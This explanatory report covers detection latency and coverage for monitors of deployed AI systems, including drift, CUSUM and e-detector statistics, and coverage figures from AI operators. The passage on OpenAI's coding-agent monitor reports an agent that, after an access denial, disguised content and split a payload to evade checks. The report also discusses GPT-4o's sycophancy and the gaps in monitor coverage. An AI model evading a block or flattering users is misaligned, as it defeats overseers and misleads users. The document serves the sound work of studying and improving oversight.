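# Detection latency and coverage: measuring how well a deployed AI system is monitored

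## What do detection latency and coverage tell us about a deployed AI system?

On 5 August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. Users complained in early August, but their complaints looked like normal feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, thirty days after the fault began.

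Two quantities describe how well an operator watches for changes of this kind. *Detection latency* is the time, or the number of outputs, between the start of a change and the first correct alarm. *Coverage* is the share of a system's behaviour that some monitor examines and would flag if it were wrong. A monitor is any automatic or human process that examines the system's activity and can raise an alarm. Coverage can mean the share of all requests that a monitor examines or the share of important kinds of behaviour for which a monitor exists, and an operator can do well on one and badly on the other.

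Detection latency and coverage measure how well an AI system is monitored after release. Before release, developers test the model on questions they have chosen, under conditions they control. Once deployed, the system runs for months on whatever questions it receives, gives varying answers even to identical ones, and is part of software that its operator keeps changing.

### What can change after release

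A user's question passes through more than a trained model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the possible changes to a deployed system into three layers. The model layer contains the weights, the numbers set by training. A provider changes them by training further, distilling the model into a smaller one, or quantizing it, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save computation. The system layer includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the safety classifiers, the component that retrieves documents, the tools the model may call, and the routing that picks a server or a model for each request. The surface layer is the product through which people reach the model, either a chatbot or an API (the interface through which other software calls the model). For example, a customer who calls a GPT-5 model through Microsoft's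 Azure cloud gets content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not apply.

An AI model can change while its API name stays the same. According to Abraham and Bucknall's reconstruction from DeepSeek's release notes, the name deepseek-chat referred to ten documented releases in succession over nineteen months. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists the effects such changes can have on a business that relies on the model, including lower accuracy, refusals of requests that used to work, and output that other programs can no longer parse. Changes can also affect behaviour that matters for safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who ran ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two measurements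 cannot show when in those two months the reversal began, or whether it happened suddenly.

A deployed system can get worse without any change to the model's weights. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that it had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it shipped a caching bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The API was unaffected, so testing the models only through the API would not have revealed these problems.

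Other changes come from outside the operator's organization. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier, and treats this as a reason to change what its safety work covers. For an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, a new tool or new content behind an old one also changes what it can do, even when every instruction stays the same.

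### Inputs, correct answers and behaviour

Statisticians had a vocabulary for some of this well before chatbots. In a review of more than 130 publications, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs *x* and correct answers *y*. That distribution factors into two parts:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

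If only P(x) changes, people ask different questions, but the correct answer to each question stays the same. Researchers call this virtual drift. Real drift is a change in P(y|x), which means the same question now has a different correct answer. P(x) and P(y|x) often change together. *CaDrift* (2026), a generator of artificial test data, still uses this distinction.

This framework was developed for predictors that stay fixed until their owner retrains them, so it has no term for changes in a hosted language model's behavior. If *z* is the system's output, P(z|x) describes how the system responds to a given input. An update or a serving fault changes P(z|x) while the questions and correct answers stay the same. For an assistant that answers tax questions, P(x) changes when more people ask about filing deadlines in January. P(y|x) changes when Parliament alters a tax rate, and the assistant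 goes on giving last year's figure. P(z|x) changes when the provider replaces the model.

Used alone, "drift" means a lasting change in how a deployed system behaves compared with a stated reference period. Different causes can produce the same change in a metric. Suppose an assistant refuses 2% of ordinary questions and 20% of medical ones, and the medical share of its traffic rises from 5% to 15%. Its overall refusal rate climbs from 2.9% to 4.7%, although it treats each question exactly as before. An operator who sees only the total cannot tell this from a model that has become more cautious. Putting the same questions to the system again distinguishes the two cases, because it holds the distribution of inputs, P(x), constant. When a new tax rate makes the system's old answer wrong, the problem is harder to detect. The outputs do not change, so no statistic computed on them will change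 either, and somebody has to supply the new correct answer.

Drift also varies in pace. Lu and colleagues distinguish sudden drift; gradual drift, in which old and new patterns alternate for a while before the new one takes over; incremental drift, which happens in small steps; and recurring drift, in which an earlier pattern returns, as with the seasons. A staged rollout of a new model looks like gradual drift from outside, because for some days part of the traffic gets the old version and part the new. Incremental drift has hardly any clear onset, so any latency figure depends on a convention about how much change counts.

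### From onset to disclosure

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, illustrates the stages of an incident, with unusually complete dates. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

| Stage | What happens | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The change begins | Thursday 24 April, when the rollout started (complete on Friday) |
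| First visible sign | Evidence exists that somebody could notice | Early usage and user feedback over the next two days |
| Alarm | A monitor or a person flags the problem | No published time; Sunday 27 April at the latest |
| Human judgement | Someone with authority accepts that the problem is real | Sunday 27 April |
| Containment | The operator stops or reduces the harm | New system prompt late on Sunday; rollback from Monday, over about 24 hours |
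| Disclosure | The operator tells people outside | First details that week, full account on 2 May |

Detection latency is the time from onset to alarm, in this case at most about three days. *Response time* runs from the alarm to containment and includes human judgement. An alarm counts as correct only once somebody has confirmed it, so an operator can calculate a detection's latency only afterwards. Neither measure includes the time to disclosure, though the disclosure date may be what matters to a customer who has no monitor of their own.

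What counts as an alarm is partly a matter of choice, and that choice can change the measured latency considerably. Anthropic began to look into reports about Claude Code in early March 2026, could not at first distinguish them from normal variation, and reversed the 4 March change on 7 April. If the early complaints count as the alarm, the latency is a matter of days and the response time is about a month, but much of that month becomes latency if an alarm has to stand out from normal variation. A published latency therefore means little unless the operator also states what it counted as an alarm.

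### Kinds of monitor

The oldest method is to put a fixed set of test questions to the system again and again. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in language-model systems, gives a simple statistic for comparing one version with the next:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces for request *x* (answer, abstain, escalate, authorize an action), and D is the probability that two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome for the same request. If thirty requests in a thousand go from answered to refused and thirty others go from refused to answered, D is 0.06 even though the refusal rate is unchanged. D does not detect an answer that goes from right to wrong, because the type of outcome is the same. A small D also does not prove that the system changed, because a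 single version can respond differently when a request is repeated. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Calibrated Instrument*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that repeating a question to the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

Statistics over live traffic, such as refusal rates, answer lengths or failed tool calls, can cover every request with little computation. But as the refusal example showed, they can shift because the questions changed or because the system did, and it is hard to tell which from the statistics alone.

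A second language model can read transcripts and score them. *MOSS* (2026), a production monitor for search and recommendation systems, uses such a judge. Each run stores the mean and median score, the share of cases at or below an alert threshold, and the identity of the judge model, then compares the scores with two earlier windows. The judge's identity is recorded because its provider may update it without notice. A change in prompt or response format also moved one judge's AUC (a measure of how well scores separate good cases from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by roughly 0.04. A drop in scores may therefore be caused by either the system or the judge.

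A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal numbers a model computes while producing an answer and estimates from them whether, for example, the answer is deceptive. Only someone who runs the model or has its weights can use one.

User reports require little from the operator and aren't limited to a fixed list of problems. In both Anthropic cases, they came before any internal alarm. Most are anecdotes, but some draw on systematic analysis. InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found a shift from researching a task first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but it explains symptoms close to those she described.

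Finally, ordinary security alerts fire when there is an unexpected network connection or when credentials are used from the wrong place. They don't require a theory of how a model behaves, but they don't detect problems that involve no breach of the computer system, such as flattery and bad advice.

### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a fault affects 0.8% of them, or 8,000. A monitor that scores a random 1% of traffic within a second will examine about 80 faulty answers a day, and it can raise an alarm quickly if it detects them. If that 1% instead comes from a single type of server that the fault does not affect, the monitor will still return each score within a second but will never examine a faulty answer. A monitor that checks all the traffic and reports once a month examines every faulty answer, but up to 240,000 of them will have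 gone out by the time the report arrives.

Examining a faulty answer doesn't help if the monitor isn't set up to check for that kind of fault. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. None of the company's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so running the same tests on more traffic would not have measured it.

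Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, formally defines the limiting case. If every measurement in use stays at its normal values during a failure, the mean time to detection is infinite, and remains so until someone adds a monitor, a person reads the outputs, or the harm shows up elsewhere. She separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those for which a known monitor was missing. The lack of a sycophancy test looks like the second, more hopeful kind. In one example she cites, from a study of agents by Pandey, accuracy held steady at 0.86 to 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

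Bajaj also finds that 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. I would not generalize that percentage to all AI systems. The preprint has a single author, and one of its failure classes is silent by definition. Its cases also come from court papers, regulatory filings and public postmortems, which seldom include faults that operators caught within minutes.

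### What practitioners say is missing

The broadest survey of the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as report AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The report divides monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service and its infrastructure keep working. Human-factors monitoring covers transparency and the quality of people's interactions with the system. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws and internal rules. Monitoring of large-scale impacts includes whether a system promotes human flourishing.

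An operator might therefore have excellent figures for the first two categories and none for the rest. Operational and compliance monitoring also received less attention in both the workshop remarks and the literature. Human factors came up relatively more in the workshops than in the papers, while security came up relatively more in the papers.

Much of what participants found lacking relates to latency or coverage, though they used other terms. They had no agreed standards to monitor against and often did not know what to measure. They wanted performance baselines and thresholds for how far a system may deviate before somebody acts, which are needed to define an alarm. They lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and they named detecting drift as a barrier. Logs were scattered across distributed infrastructure, which makes it hard to determine the total needed to calculate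 a monitor's coverage. One participant expected user feedback to be biased because people would ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Another raised a problem with response time, saying it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor finds an anomaly.

These opinions come from notes that Rao and colleagues call near-verbatim, and they show what troubles practitioners but not how common each problem is. The size of the group is also slightly uncertain, because the report gives a total of over 250 participants but attendance figures that add up to 216. Participants had more questions than answers about how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" AI 800-4 does not answer that question, and it does not define detection latency or coverage as a measure.

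## How is detection latency measured?

Statisticians have had a measure of detection latency since the 1950s. It comes from industrial quality control, where an inspector examines items one after another and has to decide when a machine has started to produce more bad ones. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) applies the same theory to deployed language models. A monitor scores each completed interaction (the prompt, the response and any feedback that follows), and the operator watches the scores for a lasting change. The simplest score is 1 for a bad output and 0 for an acceptable one.

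### The formal setting

The scores, in order of arrival, are X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. Before some unknown point ν they follow a distribution f₀, which describes the system in its reference period. From ν onwards they follow a different distribution, f₁. The monitor raises its alarm at output τ, which must be a *stopping time*, meaning that whether the alarm goes off at output *n* may depend only on the first *n* scores. So if an analyst looks at a chart in June and sees that the trouble began in March, the detection still dates from June.

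The latency of one detection is τ − ν, counted in judged outputs. Chance makes this number vary from one occasion to the next, so the theory works with averages. If the change comes at ν, the expected latency is

$$E_\nu[\tau-\nu \mid \tau\ge\nu]$$

where the condition leaves out cases in which the alarm had already gone off before the change. The result can depend on ν, and an operator does not know ν in advance. The statistician Moshe Pollak therefore proposed taking the largest value over all possible ν. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, had used a stricter measure, which also assumes the least favourable scores before the change:

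$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ E_\nu\left[(\tau-\nu)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\nu-1}\right]$$

The superscript plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, and "ess sup" is the worst case over all histories that have some chance of occurring. For example, an unusually clean week just before a fault could leave a monitor's running total low and delay its alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this measure pessimistic. They also discuss a Bayesian alternative that averages over a probability distribution for ν, but to use it, an operator must first estimate how often changes are likely to happen.

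### Why latency needs a false-alarm interval

A monitor that raises an alarm at every output has a latency of zero and is of no use to anybody. A latency figure therefore means nothing until the operator also states the false-alarm interval, the average number of judged outputs before an alarm when nothing has changed:

$$\gamma = E_\infty[\tau]$$

The subscript ∞ means that the change never happens. γ is 1 for the monitor that always alarms, while both γ and the latency are infinite for a monitor that never alarms.

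Useful monitors lie in between, and most have a threshold. Raising it increases both the detection delay and the average time before a false alarm. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements that have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot of the raw data. With a threshold of 2, their procedure raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted to the change sooner, but it would also have given a false alarm at observation 112.

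The interval is an average, and the actual waiting time for a false alarm varies. When outputs are independent, the waiting time roughly follows an exponential distribution, so a monitor with an interval of one million judged outputs still has about a 9.5% chance of raising a false alarm within the first 100,000. The interval an operator can tolerate also depends on volume. One false alarm per million judged outputs means one a day for a service that judges a million outputs daily, and about one every three months for one that judges 10,000.

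### CUSUM for a yes/no judgement

E. S. Page published the CUSUM procedure in 1954. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, Page evaluated it by the average run length to a false alarm and the average run length to detection when the change is present from the first observation. Xie and colleagues show that, for CUSUM, a change at the first observation gives the worst-case latency under both Pollak's and Lorden's definitions. An operator using CUSUM can therefore estimate the worst case by simulating a system that is faulty from the start.

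CUSUM improves on a simpler tool, the Shewhart chart, which compares only the current observation with a limit. For single yes/no judgements a Shewhart chart either alarms at every bad output or never alarms. CUSUM keeps a running sum W, which starts at zero:

$$W_n=\max\left(0,\ W_{n-1}+\ell(X_n)\right)$$

It raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold *b*. The step ℓ is the logarithm of a ratio, namely how probable the latest score is under the new behaviour divided by how probable it is under the old. If p₀ is the old rate of bad outputs and p₁ the new one, then

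$$\ell(1)=\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0},\qquad \ell(0)=\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

Hospitals use the same weights to watch for a rise in adverse events. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* defines p₁ as the smallest failure rate that would be unacceptable. With this definition, the operator sets p₁ by deciding how much change matters and doesn't need to predict what the next fault will look like.

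Suppose bad outputs normally make up 1% of the total and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2%. Each bad output then adds ln 2 = 0.693 to W, and each good one subtracts 0.0102, so it takes about 68 good outputs to cancel one bad output. If the first fifty outputs are good, W stays at zero, because the formula does not let it go lower. A bad output then raises W to 0.693, forty good ones bring it down to 0.287, and another bad one raises it to 0.980.

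At the old rate, a typical hundred outputs contain one bad and 99 good, which changes the sum W by 0.693 − 1.005 = −0.312, so W keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate, a typical fifty outputs contain one bad and 49 good, which adds 0.196, or 0.0039 per output, so W begins to climb.

Without the zero limit, a long quiet period would build up a large negative sum, which a later fault would have to cancel before triggering an alarm. This version detects only rises, but a fall can matter too, for instance in the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, on the monitoring of surgeons, describes a two-sided form with a separate sum for each direction.

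### The best latency that any monitor can reach

The average gain per output after the change has a name, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the new behaviour from the old. For a yes/no judgement it is

$$D(f_1\|f_0)=p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

It is the average amount of evidence for the change that each output provides after the change. It is zero if the old and new behaviour are identical, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart.

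Lorden proved that no stopping rule can do much better than a limit set by this divergence. If the false-alarm interval is at least γ, then as γ grows,

$$\text{worst-case latency}\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\|f_0)}\,(1+o(1))$$

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks towards zero. Lai later proved the same bound for Pollak's milder measure. CUSUM with the threshold b = ln γ attains it in the limit. The logarithm appears because, while nothing has changed, the chance that W climbs to a height *b* by luck falls roughly as e^(−b). Adding 2.3 to the threshold makes false alarms ten times rarer, and after a real change W needs only 2.3/D more outputs to cover the extra distance.

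Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that Page's rule is optimal at every false-alarm interval, not only in the limit. No other rule with the same interval has a lower worst-case latency under Lorden's measure. Strictly, this holds for a slightly modified recursion. The theorem assumes that outputs are independent and that the operator knows both f₀ and f₁.

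For the rise from 1% to 2%, the divergence is 0.02 × 0.6931 − 0.98 × 0.01015 = 0.00391. If the operator accepts one false alarm per million judged outputs, ln γ is 13.82. Dividing ln γ by the divergence gives a latency of about 3,530 judged outputs.

This figure is a first-order approximation, and a rather poor one at this false-alarm interval. The threshold b = ln γ guarantees an interval of *at least* γ, but for so small a change it is far more cautious than it needs to be. A standard diffusion approximation, which treats the jumpy sum as a continuous random motion, comes closer:

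$$\gamma\approx\frac{e^{x}-x-1}{D(f_0\|f_1)},\qquad \text{latency}\approx\frac{x-1+e^{-x}}{D(f_1\|f_0)}$$

Here *x* is the threshold plus a small allowance for how far the sum overshoots it, and D(f₀‖f₁) = 0.00312 is the average loss per output before the change. An interval of one million requires an *x* of about 8.05, which means an actual threshold near 7.8 and a latency of about 1,800.

| False-alarm interval (judged outputs) | Latency, first-order formula | Latency, diffusion approximation |
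|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,350 | 670 |
| 100,000 | 2,940 | 1,220 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,530 | 1,800 |
| 10,000,000 | 4,120 | 2,390 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 3.5 in the top row and 1.7 in the bottom row, and the ratio approaches 1 only for extremely long intervals. In both columns, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a little under 600 outputs to the latency, so an operator can greatly reduce false alarms without waiting much longer.

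At the new rate, 1,800 judged outputs include about 36 bad ones, compared with the usual 18. Judging that many takes half an hour at one output per second, or eighteen days at a hundred per day. Only judged outputs count toward the total, so examining just a sample of the traffic lengthens the wait in hours or days.

The size of the change affects detection latency far more than the false-alarm interval does. By the first-order formula, a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 335 judged outputs to detect, and a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 12,600. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the difference, so detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many judged outputs.

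### Changes of unknown size, and changes that creep in

Operators rarely know how large the next change will be. In a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 2%, gains and losses cancel at a bad-output rate of 1.44%. If the real rate settles at 1.4%, the sum still tends to fall, and an alarm occurs only by chance. At 1.5%, the sum climbs about a tenth as fast as at 2%. A larger change than expected is less of a problem. At 5%, the sum gains 0.025 per output on average, compared with 0.041 for a CUSUM designed for 5%.

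One remedy is to estimate the new rate from the data, trying every possible starting point for the change. This is called the generalized likelihood ratio method. It often works well, but Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that a direct implementation needs more memory and computing time with every observation. Looking back over only a limited window solves that problem, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

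Another option is to run several detectors designed for different sizes of change and alarm on their average. The added latency is easy to work out if the detectors' values are averaged before taking the logarithm, so that the threshold is γ itself. The average of K detectors is at least any one detector's value divided by K, so if one of them suits the change, the alarm comes no later than when that detector reaches Kγ. This adds at most (ln K)/D to the latency. With ten detectors and the rise from 1% to 2%, that is at most about 590 more judged outputs.

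Incremental drift has no clear onset, and the convention for choosing one can greatly change the measured latency. Suppose the rate climbs evenly from 1% to 2% over 10,000 outputs. The sum has no tendency to rise until the rate passes the break-even point of 1.44%, after about 4,400 outputs. An operator who counts from the first increase will report a latency at least 5,000 outputs longer than one who counts from when the rate reached 1.5%. The operator should therefore choose the convention before the test and publish it with the figure.

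Other changes end on their own, as when a faulty server drops out of service. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that an alarm raised after such a change ends should count as a miss if it comes too late to be useful. The natural measure is then the probability of an alarm while the change lasts, rather than the average delay.

### A poorly known reference period

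The false-alarm interval depends on f₀, which the operator has to estimate. Suppose the operator finds 100 bad outputs among 10,000 in the reference period and estimates a rate of 1%. The standard error is 0.1 percentage points, so a true rate of 1.2% is quite possible. If the rate has been 1.2% all along, the CUSUM with its threshold at 7.8 gives a false alarm about every 70,000 judged outputs, some fourteen times as often as the one per million the operator expects.

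Gordon and Pollak, in *Average run length to false alarm for surveillance schemes*, construct procedures for cases where some property of the distribution before the change, such as its mean, is unknown. One of these procedures uses only the ranks of the observations. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, reverses the problem by fixing the required latency for a given change and then making false alarms as rare as possible. This approach might suit an operator who knows how many harmful outputs it can tolerate but has only a rough idea of the baseline.

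A longer reference period helps if the system was stable throughout. Xie cites work by Helm and colleagues on groups of interacting agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn and their inputs adapt. But a baseline that updates itself can adjust to a slow deterioration until the bad behaviour counts as normal.

### Outputs that depend on each other

The calculations so far assume that outputs are independent, but a chatbot's outputs are not. A user's next question depends on the last answer, and an agent's mistake can affect everything it does afterwards. If a monitor judges each reply separately, one conversation with ten bad replies adds 6.93 to the sum, most of the threshold of 7.8. CUSUM counts the replies as ten independent pieces of evidence, though they may share a single cause.

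The simplest way to handle dependence between outputs is to judge whole conversations or agent sessions. *Control Charts for Time-Dependent Categorical Processes* (Weiß, 2017) describes two general strategies for scores that fall into categories. An operator can take segments at longer intervals and allow for the dependence within each segment, or monitor continuously and allow for the dependence between successive values of the chart. In theory, CUSUM can also handle dependent scores if each step compares the probability of the latest score, given all earlier scores, under the new behaviour and under the old. *Change, dependence, and discovery* describes Lai's proof that this version remains optimal in the limit, under certain conditions. But it requires a model of how each output depends on earlier ones, and such a model is hard to justify for a general-purpose assistant.

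The average interval between false alarms is also less informative when the data are dependent. Two monitors can both average one false alarm per million outputs while one produces its alarms in bursts. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) considers the interval acceptable for independent data. For other cases, it describes an alternative measure, the highest probability of a false alarm within any window of a given length.

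### Tests that remain valid however often one looks

Many operators will look at a dashboard every morning and apply an ordinary significance test to all the data collected so far, rather than run CUSUM. Such a test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who repeats it as data accumulate and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one even if nothing has changed.

*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this. Their basic tool is the *e-process*, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on a change at odds that are fair or worse. If there is no change, the gambler's chance of ever reaching twenty coins is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over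 the whole life of the system, no matter how often anyone checks.

In the 1%-to-2% example, the gambler's wealth doubles at each bad output and shrinks by about 1% at each good one. The logarithm of this wealth is Page's sum without the limit at zero, so it can fall far below zero before the rate changes, which delays detection. After 100,000 outputs at the 1% rate, the logarithm is about −312. If the rate then rises to 2%, the logarithm takes about 80,000 outputs to return to its starting value.

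Shin and colleagues solve this with the *e-detector*, which starts a new e-process at every output. By output *n*, *n* gamblers have each brought one coin, so while nothing has changed the expected total is at most *n*. More generally, an e-detector M satisfies, for every stopping time τ,

$$E_\infty[M_\tau]\le E_\infty[\tau]$$

If the alarm goes off when M reaches γ, then γ ≤ E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ], so the false-alarm interval is at least γ. The proof requires neither independence nor an exact f₀. Its guarantee is weaker than the lifetime guarantee of a single e-process, because it ensures only that false alarms are rare.

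For yes/no judgements, the guarantee holds for the e-detector built from the 1%-to-2% weights if the chance of a bad output, given everything that came before, never exceeds 1%. The baseline can vary below that limit. But once a conversation has gone wrong, the chance of another bad reply is probably far above 1%, so the operator still has to judge conversations as units or choose weights that allow for this.

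How much latency this guarantee adds depends on the construction. Shin and colleagues describe one version that adds up all the e-processes and one that, like CUSUM, in effect keeps only the largest. With the threshold that guarantees an interval of one million, a rough calculation for the 1%-to-2% example gives a latency of about 2,000 judged outputs for the adding version and 3,300 for the version that keeps the largest. CUSUM needs about 1,800 if the operator knows the baseline exactly and sets the threshold accordingly. An extra 200 outputs seems a small delay to accept for a guarantee that holds when the baseline is uncertain. For some broad families of distributions, Shin and colleagues prove that latency grows at the slowest possible rate as false alarms become rarer, though their analysis of delay assumes that outputs after the change are independent of those before it. Covering an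 unknown size of change adds latency here too, and *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of detectors in the mixture depends on the threshold and on how much the old and new behaviour differ.

### Estimating the latency of a real monitor

A real monitor includes a judge that makes mistakes, a data pipeline with its own delays, and perhaps a person who reads alerts only on weekdays. No formula covers all of that, so an operator has to measure detection latency.

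One way to measure detection latency is to run the monitor on past data in which the time of a change is known, and see how long after the change it raises an alarm. Shin and colleagues did this with eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved sharply after LeBron James returned in 2014. They defined the old behaviour as an average score difference of −1 or worse per game and looked for a rise to above +1. They set the false-alarm interval to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, James's first after his return.

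For an AI system, the deployment log often records the onset. Anthropic, for instance, knows that the Claude Code caching bug shipped on 26 March. A replay also needs the stored outputs and the version of the judge in use at the time, since a newer judge may score them differently. If the threshold was set using the same incidents, the monitor will look faster than it is. An operator also can't replay changes that nobody noticed, so the measurement leaves them out.

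Planting faults avoids that last problem. The operator picks a random moment and from then on mixes enough known bad outputs into the stream that the monitor reads to raise the bad share from 1% to 2%, without sending them to users. The operator then knows the exact onset and can repeat the test many times. Repetition is necessary because latency varies widely between trials. In the 1%-to-2% example, its standard deviation is around 1,000 judged outputs, so twenty trials estimate the average only to within a couple of hundred outputs. The operator should also run trials with no planted fault, because a monitor that often gives false alarms will sometimes give one just after a planted onset, which will look like a quick detection. Planted faults test only for problems that somebody has thought of, so a monitor may catch all of them and still miss the next real fault. In experiments of this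 kind on language models, results vary a great deal with the type of change.

Some planted faults will not trigger an alarm before the test ends, and how the operator counts them can greatly change the measured latency. Suppose an operator plants ten faults and waits thirty days. The monitor detects six of them, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 days, and misses four. The average latency of the six is three days. But the other four have latencies of at least thirty days each, so the average over all ten is at least 13.8 days. Statisticians call such observations *censored*, meaning that only a lower limit on their value is known. The median is more robust. For all ten faults it is five days, however long the four missed faults would have taken to detect.

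Leaving missed faults out of the average can also make a better monitor look worse. If an improved version finds two of the four missed faults after twenty days each, the average rises from 3 days to 7.25. An operator that had promised its customers a low average latency would have a reason to turn off the improvement.

*CGR-CUSUM* compares several monitoring charts on real hospital data about medical implant failures. The charts that update continuously were much faster than a yes/no CUSUM, which waits to see whether each implant fails within a year. But the two faster charts missed two hospitals that the slower one flagged, and one gave one false detection while the other gave two. Comparing average delays among detected hospitals would not have shown these misses.

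An operator knows how many faults it planted, but nobody knows how many real changes occurred. A report of average latency from past incidents should therefore also include the share of planted faults that the monitor found within a stated time.

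## What does it mean for behaviour to be covered?

A coverage figure is a fraction, so it means little until the operator states the total. "We monitor 99%" could mean 99% of requests, of the places where the model runs, of the harmful behaviours on a list, or of the text an agent produces while it works.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it monitors 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, which write and run software for its staff. These agents can access some company systems, read the code behind the company's safeguards and, in some cases, try to alter those safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor in some detail.

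The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. After a session ends, it reads all the messages, tool calls, tool outputs, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes down as it works. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules, gives each suspicious case a category and a severity, and alerts staff. People see only the sessions that the monitor flags.

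Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming. In one flagged session, an agent received an "Access is denied" error, then tried to disguise suspicious content and split a payload into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the evasion and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

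If "tens of millions" means 20 million, one session in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. The unread 0.1% could then be almost 20,000 sessions, about twenty times the number of alerts. Those sessions come mainly from bespoke or local setups, so they are not a random sample, and agents may behave differently in them.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its completion. For a five-minute session, the review therefore comes at most 35 minutes after anything the agent did. But if an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a six-hour session, the review may come 6 hours and 20 minutes later, and the agent is still working for most of that time. Reviewing sessions within 30 minutes of their end limits detection latency only if sessions have a maximum length. OpenAI acknowledges that a faster monitor would be more useful for security, and that it could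 eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

### Share of traffic

Traffic coverage depends on the unit being counted, although it seems the easiest kind of coverage to calculate because the logs supply the total. Suppose an agent session consists of 200 calls to the model and a monitor reads a random 0.2% of all calls. Its coverage of calls is 0.2%, but the chance that it reads at least one call from the session is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%, so an operator could also claim to sample about a third of such sessions. In a sampled session, the monitor would usually read only one of the 200 calls and would probably miss a harmful act in any of the others.

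Anthropic gives separate rates for different kinds of internal traffic. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists these rates from the company's 186-page document. In this list, a scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, and a completion is the text the model produces in one call.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
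|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
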